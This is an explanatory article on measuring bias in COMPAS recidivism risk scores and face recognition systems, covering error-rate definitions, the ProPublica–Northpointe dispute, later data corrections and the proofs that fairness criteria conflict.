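# Bias in Recidivism Scores and Face Recognition, and What It Teaches Other Fields Such as Disaster Management

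## How recidivism scores and face recognition work, and how their errors are counted

A recidivism risk score is a number or grade that estimates a person's chance of being arrested again or missing court. Face recognition software estimates how alike two faces are, usually to check or discover who someone is. Courts, prisons and probation offices in the United States use risk scores, and police forces, border agencies and phone makers in many countries use face recognition. Both became standard examples of algorithmic bias after journalists and researchers reported that the tools' mistakes fell more heavily on some groups than others.

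Disaster risk management is the work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from disasters such as floods and earthquakes. Since about 2019, its specialists have cited recidivism scores and face recognition as warnings for their field.

### From questionnaire to grade

The best-known risk scores come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a software package that the company Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire on arrival in jail, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a news organisation's account of its own study. The software combines answers and criminal history in a formula. Northpointe gives the one for violent recidivism in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), without the values of the weights (w):

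score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Each weight reflects how strongly that item was associated with new violent offences among people Northpointe had already studied. Age has a large weight, which can produce odd-looking results. Northpointe describes a hypothetical man of 51 with five earlier arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33, who gets a grade of only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, his grade would be 8.

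The grade ranks a person against a reference sample of offenders, called the norm group. Northpointe sorts the norm group's raw scores and divides them into ten roughly equal parts, numbered from lowest to highest. A person's grade is the number of the part their own raw score falls in. Grades 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A grade of 4 means that about 30% of the norm group have lower grades and 60% have higher ones, not that the person has a 40% chance of arrest. Agencies can choose among eight norm groups, such as men on probation or women in jail, so the same answers can lead to different grades at different agencies.

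Northpointe also sells a scale for pretrial decisions. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the company built it from data on 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, starting with 38 candidate variables and using a statistical procedure to discard the weaker ones. The version without age keeps eight items, including pending charges, missed court dates, drug history and employment. The scale ranks people modestly better than chance. Given one defendant who later missed court or was arrested for a new felony and one who did neither, it rates the first as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

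The Kent County data have two weaknesses that recur throughout this subject. The first is selective labels, which means that the outcome is known only for some people. The sample included only defendants whom courts had released, so nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The second is that the outcome is a proxy label, a recorded event that stands in for the one of interest. Northpointe wanted to predict misconduct and measured it by counting missed hearings and felony arrests. Arrest records omit crimes that police never solve and include people who did nothing wrong. For part of this sample, the count could also miss crimes committed outside Kent County.

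Officials consult such scores at many stages. Broward County uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* describes how some courts use risk scores to help set bond amounts. Probation offices use them to sort their caseloads. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) explains how to put the results into the report that a judge reads before sentencing. The score is advice at every stage. Northpointe expects staff to disagree with it in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it when they do.

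The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), another pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors such as age, pending charges and earlier convictions. APPR publishes the points in *How the PSA Works*, whereas Northpointe discloses the weights of COMPAS's pretrial scale only to licensed users and "stakeholders". A jurisdiction that adopts the PSA must write its own table linking scores to release conditions, which makes the cut-offs an explicit local policy.

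### One hundred invented defendants

To count a score's errors, an analyst needs a threshold above which a case counts as flagged. COMPAS scores are grouped into bands, but no band requires detention, so the choice of threshold is partly the analyst's. ProPublica flagged every score above 4, then checked the results with only scores above 7 flagged.

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants and follows them for two years. Police arrest 40 of them again. With the threshold at 4, the results are these:

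| | Flagged (5–10) | Not flagged (1–4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not arrested again | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted event happens, is 40%. The selection rate, the share flagged, is 50%.

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the score flagged, which is 20 of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate is the share of people arrested again whom the score missed, which is 10 of 40, or 25%. The score flagged the other 30, so its detection rate is 75%. Of the 50 people flagged, 30 were arrested again, so 60% of the flags were right.

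People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that were wrong. Both count the same 20 people, but the false positive rate divides them by everyone without a new arrest, which gives 33%, while the share of wrong flags divides them by everyone flagged, which gives 40%. Much of the dispute over COMPAS arose because people had different denominators in mind.

Raising the threshold for a flag lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, and lowering both at once requires a more accurate score. Suppose 30 of the flagged people have medium grades and 20 have high ones, and police arrest 15 from each group. If only high grades count as flags, the false positive rate drops from 33% to 8% (5 of 60), and the false negative rate rises from 25% to 63% (25 of 40).

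### From photograph to match

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the three steps of a face recognition program. A detector finds the face and crops the photo around it, often to only 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network, trained on photos of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, turns the crop into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then compares two templates and produces a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. No two photos of a face are identical, so the score is a matter of degree, and someone has to set the threshold above which it counts as a match.

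The table above also describes face recognition if the 100 cases are pairs of photos, 40 showing the same person twice and 60 showing two different people, and "flagged" means "declared a match". The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the program declares a match, here 20 of 60. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it fails to match, here 10 of 40. Both rates are too high for practical use. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) points out that operators almost always set the threshold so that false matches are far rarer than false non-matches.

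Most systems apply the same threshold to everybody. If strangers within one group tend to get higher similarity scores than strangers within another, that group suffers more false matches. A difference in an error rate between groups is called a demographic differential. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US standards agency NIST, insist that testers report both error rates for each group at one fixed threshold. But many academic papers adjust the threshold for each group until the false match rates are equal, which hides the gap that users of a real system would encounter.

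How much an error matters depends on the task, and public debate often runs four tasks together.

One-to-one matching checks a face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner looks at the screen. After a false non-match, the user usually just has to try again, while a false match lets an impostor in.

One-to-many matching searches for a face in a gallery of many. British police run over 25,000 searches a month of images stored on the Police National Database, using pictures from CCTV, doorbells or social media, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The program returns the most similar faces, and trained staff judge them by eye. False matches become more likely as the gallery grows. With a false match rate of one in a million per pair, a search through 180,000 images would return at least one wrong face about 16% of the time, if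 the comparisons are independent. For this reason the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) counts errors per search, as the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return somebody above the threshold. Some investigators use no threshold and ask for the top 50 candidates. Every search for an absent person then yields false candidates, so the outcome depends on how well the human reviewer chooses, as Grother and colleagues note.

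Live scanning compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Almost nobody who walks past is on the list, so the base rate is tiny, and the error rate can look very different depending on whether false alerts are divided by the number of people scanned who aren't on the list or by the total number of alerts. If a camera scans 100,000 people and raises 20 alerts, 10 of them wrong, the false positive rate is about 0.01%, but half of the alerts are wrong.

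A gender classifier assigns a single photo of a face to one of a few built-in categories. It does not match the photo against others, so it cannot tell who the person is. The National Academies left such tools out of their study, but the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) mentions a government audit office that classes them as face recognition and vendors who market them that way. Two of the most cited studies of errors on Black women tested gender classifiers. Grother and colleagues object that people have used these studies as evidence against face recognition, which neither one examined.

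### Five fairness criteria

A fairness criterion in this literature requires some rate from the two-by-two table to be equal across groups. In the notation used here, Y = 1 means that the event happened, D = 1 means that the system flagged the case, S is the score, and a and b are two groups. For example, P(Y=1 | D=1, a) is the share of flagged cases in group a for which the event happened.

- Predictive parity: a flag is right equally often in every group. P(Y=1 | D=1, a) = P(Y=1 | D=1, b). The invented group's figure is 60%, so a second group would need 60% as well.
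- Calibration: a given score means the same probability of the event in every group. P(Y=1 | S=s, a) = P(Y=1 | S=s, b) for every score s. With bands in place of single grades, the invented group has 20% for low, 50% for medium and 75% for high.
- Equal error rates, or equalized odds: P(D=1 | Y=0, a) = P(D=1 | Y=0, b) and P(D=0 | Y=1, a) = P(D=0 | Y=1, b). Here a second group must match both the 33% and the 25%.
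- Equal detection rates, or equality of opportunity: the system finds true cases equally often in every group. P(D=1 | Y=1, a) = P(D=1 | Y=1, b), or 75% in the example. False positives may differ.
- Equal selection rates, or demographic parity: the system flags, or helps, the same share of every group. P(D=1 | a) = P(D=1 | b), or 50% in the example, whatever the base rates are.

Statisticians sort these measures into three families. Independence means that the output is unrelated to group, and it includes equal selection rates. Separation means that the output is unrelated to group among cases with the same true outcome, and it includes equal error rates and equal detection rates. Sufficiency means that the true outcome is unrelated to group among cases with the same output, and it includes predictive parity and calibration.

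Error rates are almost never exactly equal across groups, so evaluators have to measure the gap, and their method matters when the rates are very small. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another. The difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the second rate is 100 times the first. Howard and colleagues tested two published measures, one based on differences and one on ratios, on real error rates from 126 algorithms and found both hard to interpret. Using either measure also requires deciding how much false matches count relative to false non-matches, which is a judgment about harm that can't be derived from the error rates.

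### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that leans in one direction, whoever it affects. Northpointe uses the word this way in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* when it warns that a norm group of unusually low-risk offenders would bias the grades, giving high grades to people who are not high-risk. Such errors can also fall mostly on one group. Representation bias is poor performance on a group because the data include few or none of its members, as when developers train a face recognition network mostly on light-skinned faces.

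Most studies in this field measure unequal error between groups, which requires deciding which gaps count. The National Physical Laboratory calls a system equitable if performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people concerned. A system can pass the significance test merely because the study included too few people to detect a gap. The laboratory used a Metropolitan Police dataset with photos of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, plus about 180,000 custody images to fill out the gallery. It notes that with fewer than 401 people, differences between demographic groups would have been harder to detect.

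Whether a group is treated unjustly is a moral or legal judgment. Unequal error rates do not prove injustice, and a group can be treated unjustly even when error rates are equal. When face recognition is used to search for passport fraud, a higher false negative rate in one group helps the fraudsters in that group. If police scan ten times as many people in one community as in another, a camera with identical error rates for everyone will still produce ten times as many false alerts in the first community.

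Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute part of the rancour over COMPAS to people using "fairness" to mean different things. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) described the two sides' claims, both of which were true of the same scores. A given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, but the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants.

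## Court records: the dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* concluded from court records in Broward County, Florida, that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe and a group of criminologists analysed the same records and found no racial bias. Researchers have continued to study these records.

### How ProPublica joined scores to arrests

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. The reporters then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website, along with jail and prison records. They matched these to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates caused some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found errors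 in 3.75%, give or take 1.8 percentage points. The reporters used the sheriff's classifications of race.

ProPublica counted a person as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years of the score, the period given in Northpointe's guide. It did not count traffic tickets, arrests for missing court or charges for crimes committed before the assessment. It treated scores of 5 and above as flags because, according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. It then removed people with less than two years of records, which left 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

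| | Black, flagged (5–10) | Black, not flagged (1–4) | White, flagged (5–10) | White, not flagged (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |
| Total | 2,174 | 1,522 | 854 | 1,600 |

COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, a false positive rate of 45%. It flagged 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest, or 23%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. COMPAS missed 461 of the 966 white defendants who had a new arrest (48%) and 532 of the 1,901 Black defendants who had one (28%). Among those it flagged, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) had a new arrest.

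ProPublica based its story on the first two pairs of figures. The story also stated that COMPAS predicts recidivism correctly 61% of the time, which is easy to misread as its overall accuracy. In fact, 61% of all the defendants COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend. COMPAS classified 65% of all cases correctly.

The reporters also tried to separate race from other differences between defendants. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the odds of getting a grade above 4, using race, age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and any later arrest. They reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than similar white defendants to get a grade above 4. Their coefficients give a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no earlier offences and no later arrest about an 18% chance of such a grade, and a Black man with the same characteristics about a 26% chance.

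The score did worse at predicting violent crime. Only 20% of the people it flagged as risks for violence were arrested for a new violent crime, partly because such arrests were rare, at about 11% of that sample. The false positive rate was again about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, at 38% compared with 18%.

### The replies from Northpointe and the criminologists

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, which ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers point by point. The company's main charge was that ProPublica had neglected base rates. It accused the reporters of presenting "model errors" (false positive and false negative rates) as "target population errors" (the share of flagged people who have no new arrest and the share of unflagged people who do). In the counts above, 37% of flagged Black defendants and 41% of flagged white defendants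 had no new arrest, while 35% of unflagged Black defendants and 29% of unflagged white defendants had one. If these gaps amount to bias at all, it is leniency towards Black defendants.

The company also objected, correctly, that treating medium grades as flags inflated the false positive rate. But when ProPublica flagged only grades of 8 and above, the ratio between the rates for Black and white defendants grew from about two to about three, even though the rates fell to 16% and 5%.

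Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, criminologists from academia and government, published a reply in September 2016, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They took their definition of bias from educational and psychological testing, where a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. A difference in average scores alone does not make a test biased. They applied this standard to 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files.

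They first compared pairs of defendants of the same race, only one of whom had been re-arrested. COMPAS had given that defendant the higher grade about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. They then compared re-arrest rates within each risk band, which were 35% for Black and 29% for white defendants in the low band, 56% and 53% in the medium band, and 75% and 73% in the high band. Finally, they predicted re-arrest from age, sex and race, and found that being Black raised the odds by 45%. When they added the COMPAS grade, the increase shrank to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that a given grade means roughly the same likelihood of recidivism whatever a defendant's race.

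Flores and colleagues also complained that ProPublica had tested the tool on the wrong people, since Northpointe designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. This is a fairer criticism of Broward County, which gives the scales to defendants awaiting trial, than of ProPublica, which set out to examine the county's practice. They had a sounder objection to ProPublica's claim that high scores separated risky from safe defendants less sharply among Black people. The result had a p-value of 0.0574, which misses the usual standard for statistical significance even with a sample of over 10,000 people.

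The criminologists' tables show the same pattern that ProPublica reported. When they counted medium and high grades as flagged, they found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants. They objected less to these numbers than to treating them as a measure of bias.

Both sides therefore read the table correctly. ProPublica asked how many of the people with no new arrest COMPAS had flagged, as a defendant who stays out of trouble would. Northpointe asked how many of the flagged people had a new arrest, which is closer to what a judge looking at a grade would want to know. The answers can differ because 51% of the Black defendants had a new arrest, against 39% of the white defendants. Mathematicians soon proved that this kind of conflict is generally unavoidable when these base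 rates differ between groups.

ProPublica made one mistake in defending its reading. It calculated a likelihood ratio (the detection rate divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It then inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores were re-arrested, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The ratio measures how much a higher score raises a group's odds of re-arrest, and white defendants started with lower odds.

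### An error in the two-year file

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted defendants by assessment date and found a flaw in the data that none of the participants in the dispute seems to have noticed for three years. ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped these later defendants if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. The file therefore contained 998 recidivists who should have been excluded.

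Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The other effects depend on which people each measure counts.

| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Flags that proved right | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
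| Cases classified correctly | 64% | 62% | 67% | 69% |

Correcting the error cannot change the false positive rate, because that rate is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the error added none of them. The false negative rate hardly changes, because COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra recidivists and 63% of the others. The share of flags that were correct falls by 8 to 10 points, because the extra recidivists had added only correct flags.

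ProPublica's main finding thus still holds when its mistake is corrected. The correction weakens Northpointe's defence slightly more. In the corrected file, just over half of the flags on Black defendants and just under half of those on white defendants were correct, and the gap between the groups is a little wider. The gap in overall accuracy also grows, from about three points to more than six. Barenstein points out that both Northpointe and the criminologists had reused ProPublica's files without noticing the problem.

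### Lay people, two variables and secrecy

The dispute over race did not settle whether COMPAS predicts well enough to be worth using. In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, published a comparison of COMPAS with untrained people in the journal *Science Advances*. They recruited 400 participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offences, and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%.

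Dressel and Farid also built simple formulas. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, one formula used the seven facts available to the participants and was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. Another used only age and the number of previous convictions, and performed almost identically to COMPAS in accuracy and racial bias.

Criminologists objected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), noted that the participants saw only facts that help to predict crime, whereas a judge has to pick them out of reams of irrelevant or misleading material. The participants also learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. They earned $1 for taking part, plus a $5 bonus if they scored above 65%.

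Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants and four sets of cases. On the original Broward cases, they got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked people to predict violent re-arrest in Broward, which happened to only 11% of the defendants in that set. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback but only 60% without it, because without feedback they kept overestimating the danger even after the researchers told them the base rate.

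However, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that predicting no violent re-arrests at all would also be right 89% of the time. They therefore also tested how well people and statistical tools ranked cases by risk. In one set of cases from another state, they gave participants ten more facts about each person, including facts about work and drug use. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of the eventual recidivists, barely better than chance. The figure was 74% for the Level of Service Inventory, a rival to COMPAS, and 80% for the researchers' own formula. So statistical tools seem to beat unaided people when there is a lot of information to weigh. These results do not make COMPAS look any better against the two-variable formula.

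In Barenstein's corrected file, 36% of defendants had a new arrest, so a rule that predicts no new arrests for anyone would be right 64% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS with its threshold at 4. For white defendants alone, the rule would do slightly better than COMPAS. The grades are still useful because they separate higher-risk from lower-risk people, but "65% accurate" is a poor summary of their value.

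Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, described the 2018 study's finding of equal accuracy as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested the two-variable formula on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. It also corrected their statement that COMPAS uses 137 inputs, explaining that its risk assessment uses six and that most of the other questions concern a person's needs.

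That correction helps explain why Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker regard secrecy as a bigger problem than the one ProPublica identified. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), they tried to work out the COMPAS formula from the Broward data and argued that ProPublica's analysis was flawed. They warn against letting judges rely on secret formulas when transparent ones are available. The public seems to gain little from a secret formula if one with two public inputs predicts equally well.

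Secrecy also prevents defendants from catching mistakes. ProPublica interviewed James Rivelli, a 54-year-old with convictions for aggravated assault and drug trafficking, who was surprised that his score was only 3. He had spent five years in a Massachusetts prison and guessed that Broward County had not counted it. Records from other states are supposed to count, but a defendant who sees only the score cannot tell whether they did.

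Finally, secrecy makes it hard to tell whether race itself affects the scores. The questionnaire does not ask about race, so any effect must come through other answers. ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands, while Northpointe's published formula for violence uses exact age. If Black defendants within a band were younger on average than white ones, some of the apparent effect of race would be an effect of age.

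In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used newer methods to match or reweight defendants so that the groups had similar recorded traits. They estimate that Black defendants get scores 12% to 19% higher than comparable people, and Hispanic defendants 5% to 9% higher. The estimate for Hispanic defendants conflicts with ProPublica's regression, which found that they were less likely than similar white defendants to get a higher grade. Results that change direction with the method are weak evidence about cause. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also conclude that COMPAS worsens a bias already present in its "training dataset", by which they mean ProPublica's file. But that file contains grades from the finished product, not the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS, which are not public.

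### Time to re-arrest

A two-year cut-off treats an arrest in the first week the same as one in the twenty-third month. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) instead measures the time to a new arrest. It follows 8,690 Black and white defendants from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for some other reason, or the end of the records. The analysis counts each person only for as long as the records cover them, so it does not need a two-year file like the one Barenstein corrected.

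Within each risk band, the researchers calculated how many arrests each racial group would have had by each day if both groups faced the same risk, and compared this with the actual number. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. They found no significant difference in the medium and high bands. In the low band, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often, and the difference became statistically detectable after about nine months. The gap was 6.5 percentage points at its widest, and it persisted when the researchers compared people with the same grade.

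Flores and colleagues had also found their largest gap in the low band, where they described rates of 35% and 29% as "somewhat similar". That gap now looks real, and by the standard of calibration, a low grade understates the chance of re-arrest for Black defendants. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release may explain this, and they cite earlier work in which poor neighbourhoods raised recidivism mainly among low-risk people. They also mention that police may watch some people more closely than others after release. The Broward data cannot separate the effects of defendants' behaviour from those of policing.

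### Arrest as a proxy for crime

All the figures so far use new arrests as the measure of who reoffended. Flores and colleagues list this as one limitation of their work, yet they also write that the racial gap in average scores reflects "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism". Their data support that only if recidivism means arrest. Dressel and Farid noted that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

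An invented example shows how much this could matter. Two groups of 100 people each include 50 who reoffend. A score flags 40 people in each group, 30 who reoffend and 10 who do not, so it performs equally well for both. Police catch 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second, whether or not the score flagged them. The arrest records will therefore show base rates of 40% and 30%. Among the flagged people, 24 in the first group and 18 in the second will have a new arrest, so the flags will seem right 60% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second.

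An analyst with only the arrest records would conclude that the score is too harsh on the second group, and might correct it by raising the first group's grades relative to the second's. This change would satisfy predictive parity but penalise people for living where police make more arrests. The measured false positive rates would also be wrong, at 27% and 31% instead of the true 20% for both groups, because reoffenders whom police never catch count as false alarms.

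Nobody knows how far Broward County resembles this example. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai observe that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. For this reason, *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) rejects both equal error rates and calibration as tests of COMPAS. That may go too far if the aim is only to describe how the tool behaves, since Northpointe set out to predict arrests, and an arrest has serious consequences. But neither ProPublica's figures nor Northpointe's can show whether COMPAS predicts crime fairly.

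### People whose outcomes nobody saw

The records also have a selective labels problem. Only people who are out of custody can be arrested for a new crime in the community, and the two-year window excludes time in jail and prison. Defendants who spent most of the period in custody therefore drop out of the data, and they are unlikely to be a random sample.

Suppose a judge sees two defendants with a grade of 8, releases the one with a steady job and a supportive family, and detains the other for a long time. Only the first has an outcome in the data, so the re-arrest rate for grade 8 will probably be lower than if both had been released. If judges were also stricter with Black defendants, the Black defendants they released would tend to be safer than the released white defendants with the same grade. COMPAS would then seem to overestimate the risk of Black defendants more than it does. If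 judges were stricter with white defendants, the distortion would be in the opposite direction.

Release conditions also affect the results. A high score may lead to closer supervision or drug treatment, and if that prevents an arrest, the table records a false positive. Closer supervision can also uncover offences that would otherwise have been missed, which makes the high score look correct. Analysts would need to know what would have happened to each defendant under a different decision, but court records contain only what happened under the actual one.

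### The dataset as a benchmark

ProPublica published its data and code, which let others find its mistakes. This also gave computer scientists a convenient dataset for testing new methods of making predictions fairer. In 2019, Barenstein described the Broward data as perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field.

For that purpose the faults are more serious. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that such researchers use, lists redundant variables and leakage from the mishandled two-year window. Leakage means that the file contains information about the outcome that a real forecaster would not have. For example, everyone in the two-year file assessed after 1 April 2014 has a new arrest, so a program given the assessment dates can predict these 998 outcomes perfectly. The survey also relays advice not to use the data at all to demonstrate new fairness methods.

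*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises a longer critique by Bao and colleagues, who object to the use of arrests as the label, the lack of any reliable record of actual crime, racial bias in the other variables, errors in the recording of race, and the selection of which people have outcome data. The paper still tests its own method on the COMPAS data, so that it can be compared with an earlier method whose inventors used the same data. It presents the result as a technical comparison and makes no claim about criminal justice.

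With Barenstein's correction, the data seem good enough to describe how COMPAS scores related to re-arrest in one county in 2013 and 2014, and to check whether a new algorithm reproduces a published calculation. A method that equalises error rates on this file does so only for recorded arrests, among people who were free long enough to be re-arrested. Whether it would treat defendants more fairly depends on how the police make arrests and whom the courts release, and the file has no independent measure of either.

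## Proofs that the fairness criteria conflict

Within a year of ProPublica's story, two proofs showed that a clash like the one between its figures and Northpointe's must arise wherever the groups' base rates differ and the score makes mistakes. The proofs apply to any yes-or-no prediction, including whether two faces match or whether a storm has damaged a home. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown that their own definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

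### An identity for flags

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives its result from the two-by-two table of flags and outcomes. For a group of N people with base rate p, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right.

1. In this group, pN people have a new arrest. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
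2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
3. The false positive rate divides the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest. N cancels, which leaves

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the base rate expressed as odds. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the other two factors are equal, so the false positive rates must differ in proportion to the odds. Here are two invented groups of 300 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both:

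| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People with a new arrest | 150 | 120 |
| Correct flags | 105 | 84 |
| All flags | 175 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 70 | 56 |
| People with no new arrest | 150 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 31% |

Flagged people are equally likely to have a new arrest in both groups, and the score misses the same share of people who have a new arrest. But people with no new arrest are one and a half times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group.

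For Black defendants in Broward County, the identity gives (0.514/0.486) × (0.370/0.630) × 0.720 = 0.45, the false positive rate that ProPublica reported.

If PPV is equal and base rates are not, the identity implies that the false positive rates, the false negative rates or both must differ. In Broward, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal detection rates, the difference in base rates would have made it 1.63 times as high. The rest of the gap arose because COMPAS detected a larger share of the Black defendants who had new arrests than of the white defendants who did. Its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants partly offset this effect.

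Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every possible threshold. She also pointed out that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. If most flagged members of one group have grades of 9 or 10 and most in the other have 5 or 6, flags will be correct more often in the first group, even though each grade corresponds to the same risk in both.

Her paper also shows how the difference in false positive rates could affect punishment. Suppose that flagged defendants get the longest penalty the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people with no new arrest, the difference between the groups' average penalties is then the difference between the longest and shortest penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With Broward's rates and penalties of 2 or 12 months, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two months more on average than white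 defendants with no new arrest.

### A theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, did without a threshold by considering scores that are themselves probabilities between 0 and 1. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a share v of the people with score v have the outcome. This is slightly stricter than requiring a score to mean the same in both groups, since the score must also equal the actual probability.
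- Balance for the negative class: people for whom the event does not happen have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people for whom the event happens have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal error rates from yes-or-no flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

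If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3, calibration means that 30 of them have the outcome. Their scores also add up to 30. The same holds for every other score, so the total of all scores in the group equals the number of people with the outcome, pN.

Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The total is also (1 − p)N × x + pN × y. Setting the two totals equal and rearranging gives

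x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so do the odds p/(1 − p). Since x equals 1 − y multiplied by the odds, x and y can be the same in both groups only if y is 1 and x is 0. No score can lie above 1 or below 0, so everyone with the outcome must score exactly 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction.

When prediction is imperfect and the groups' base rates differ, a score cannot meet all the fairness criteria. Suppose a calibrated score averages 0.6 in both groups for people with a new arrest. For people without one, it will then average 0.40 in the group with a 50% base rate and 0.27 in the group with a 40% base rate.

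The proof applies to any method of producing scores. Using race as an input does not remove the conflict, and neither does randomly assigning different scores to similar people. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so a court can't avoid the conflict by replacing COMPAS with judges who estimate risk themselves.

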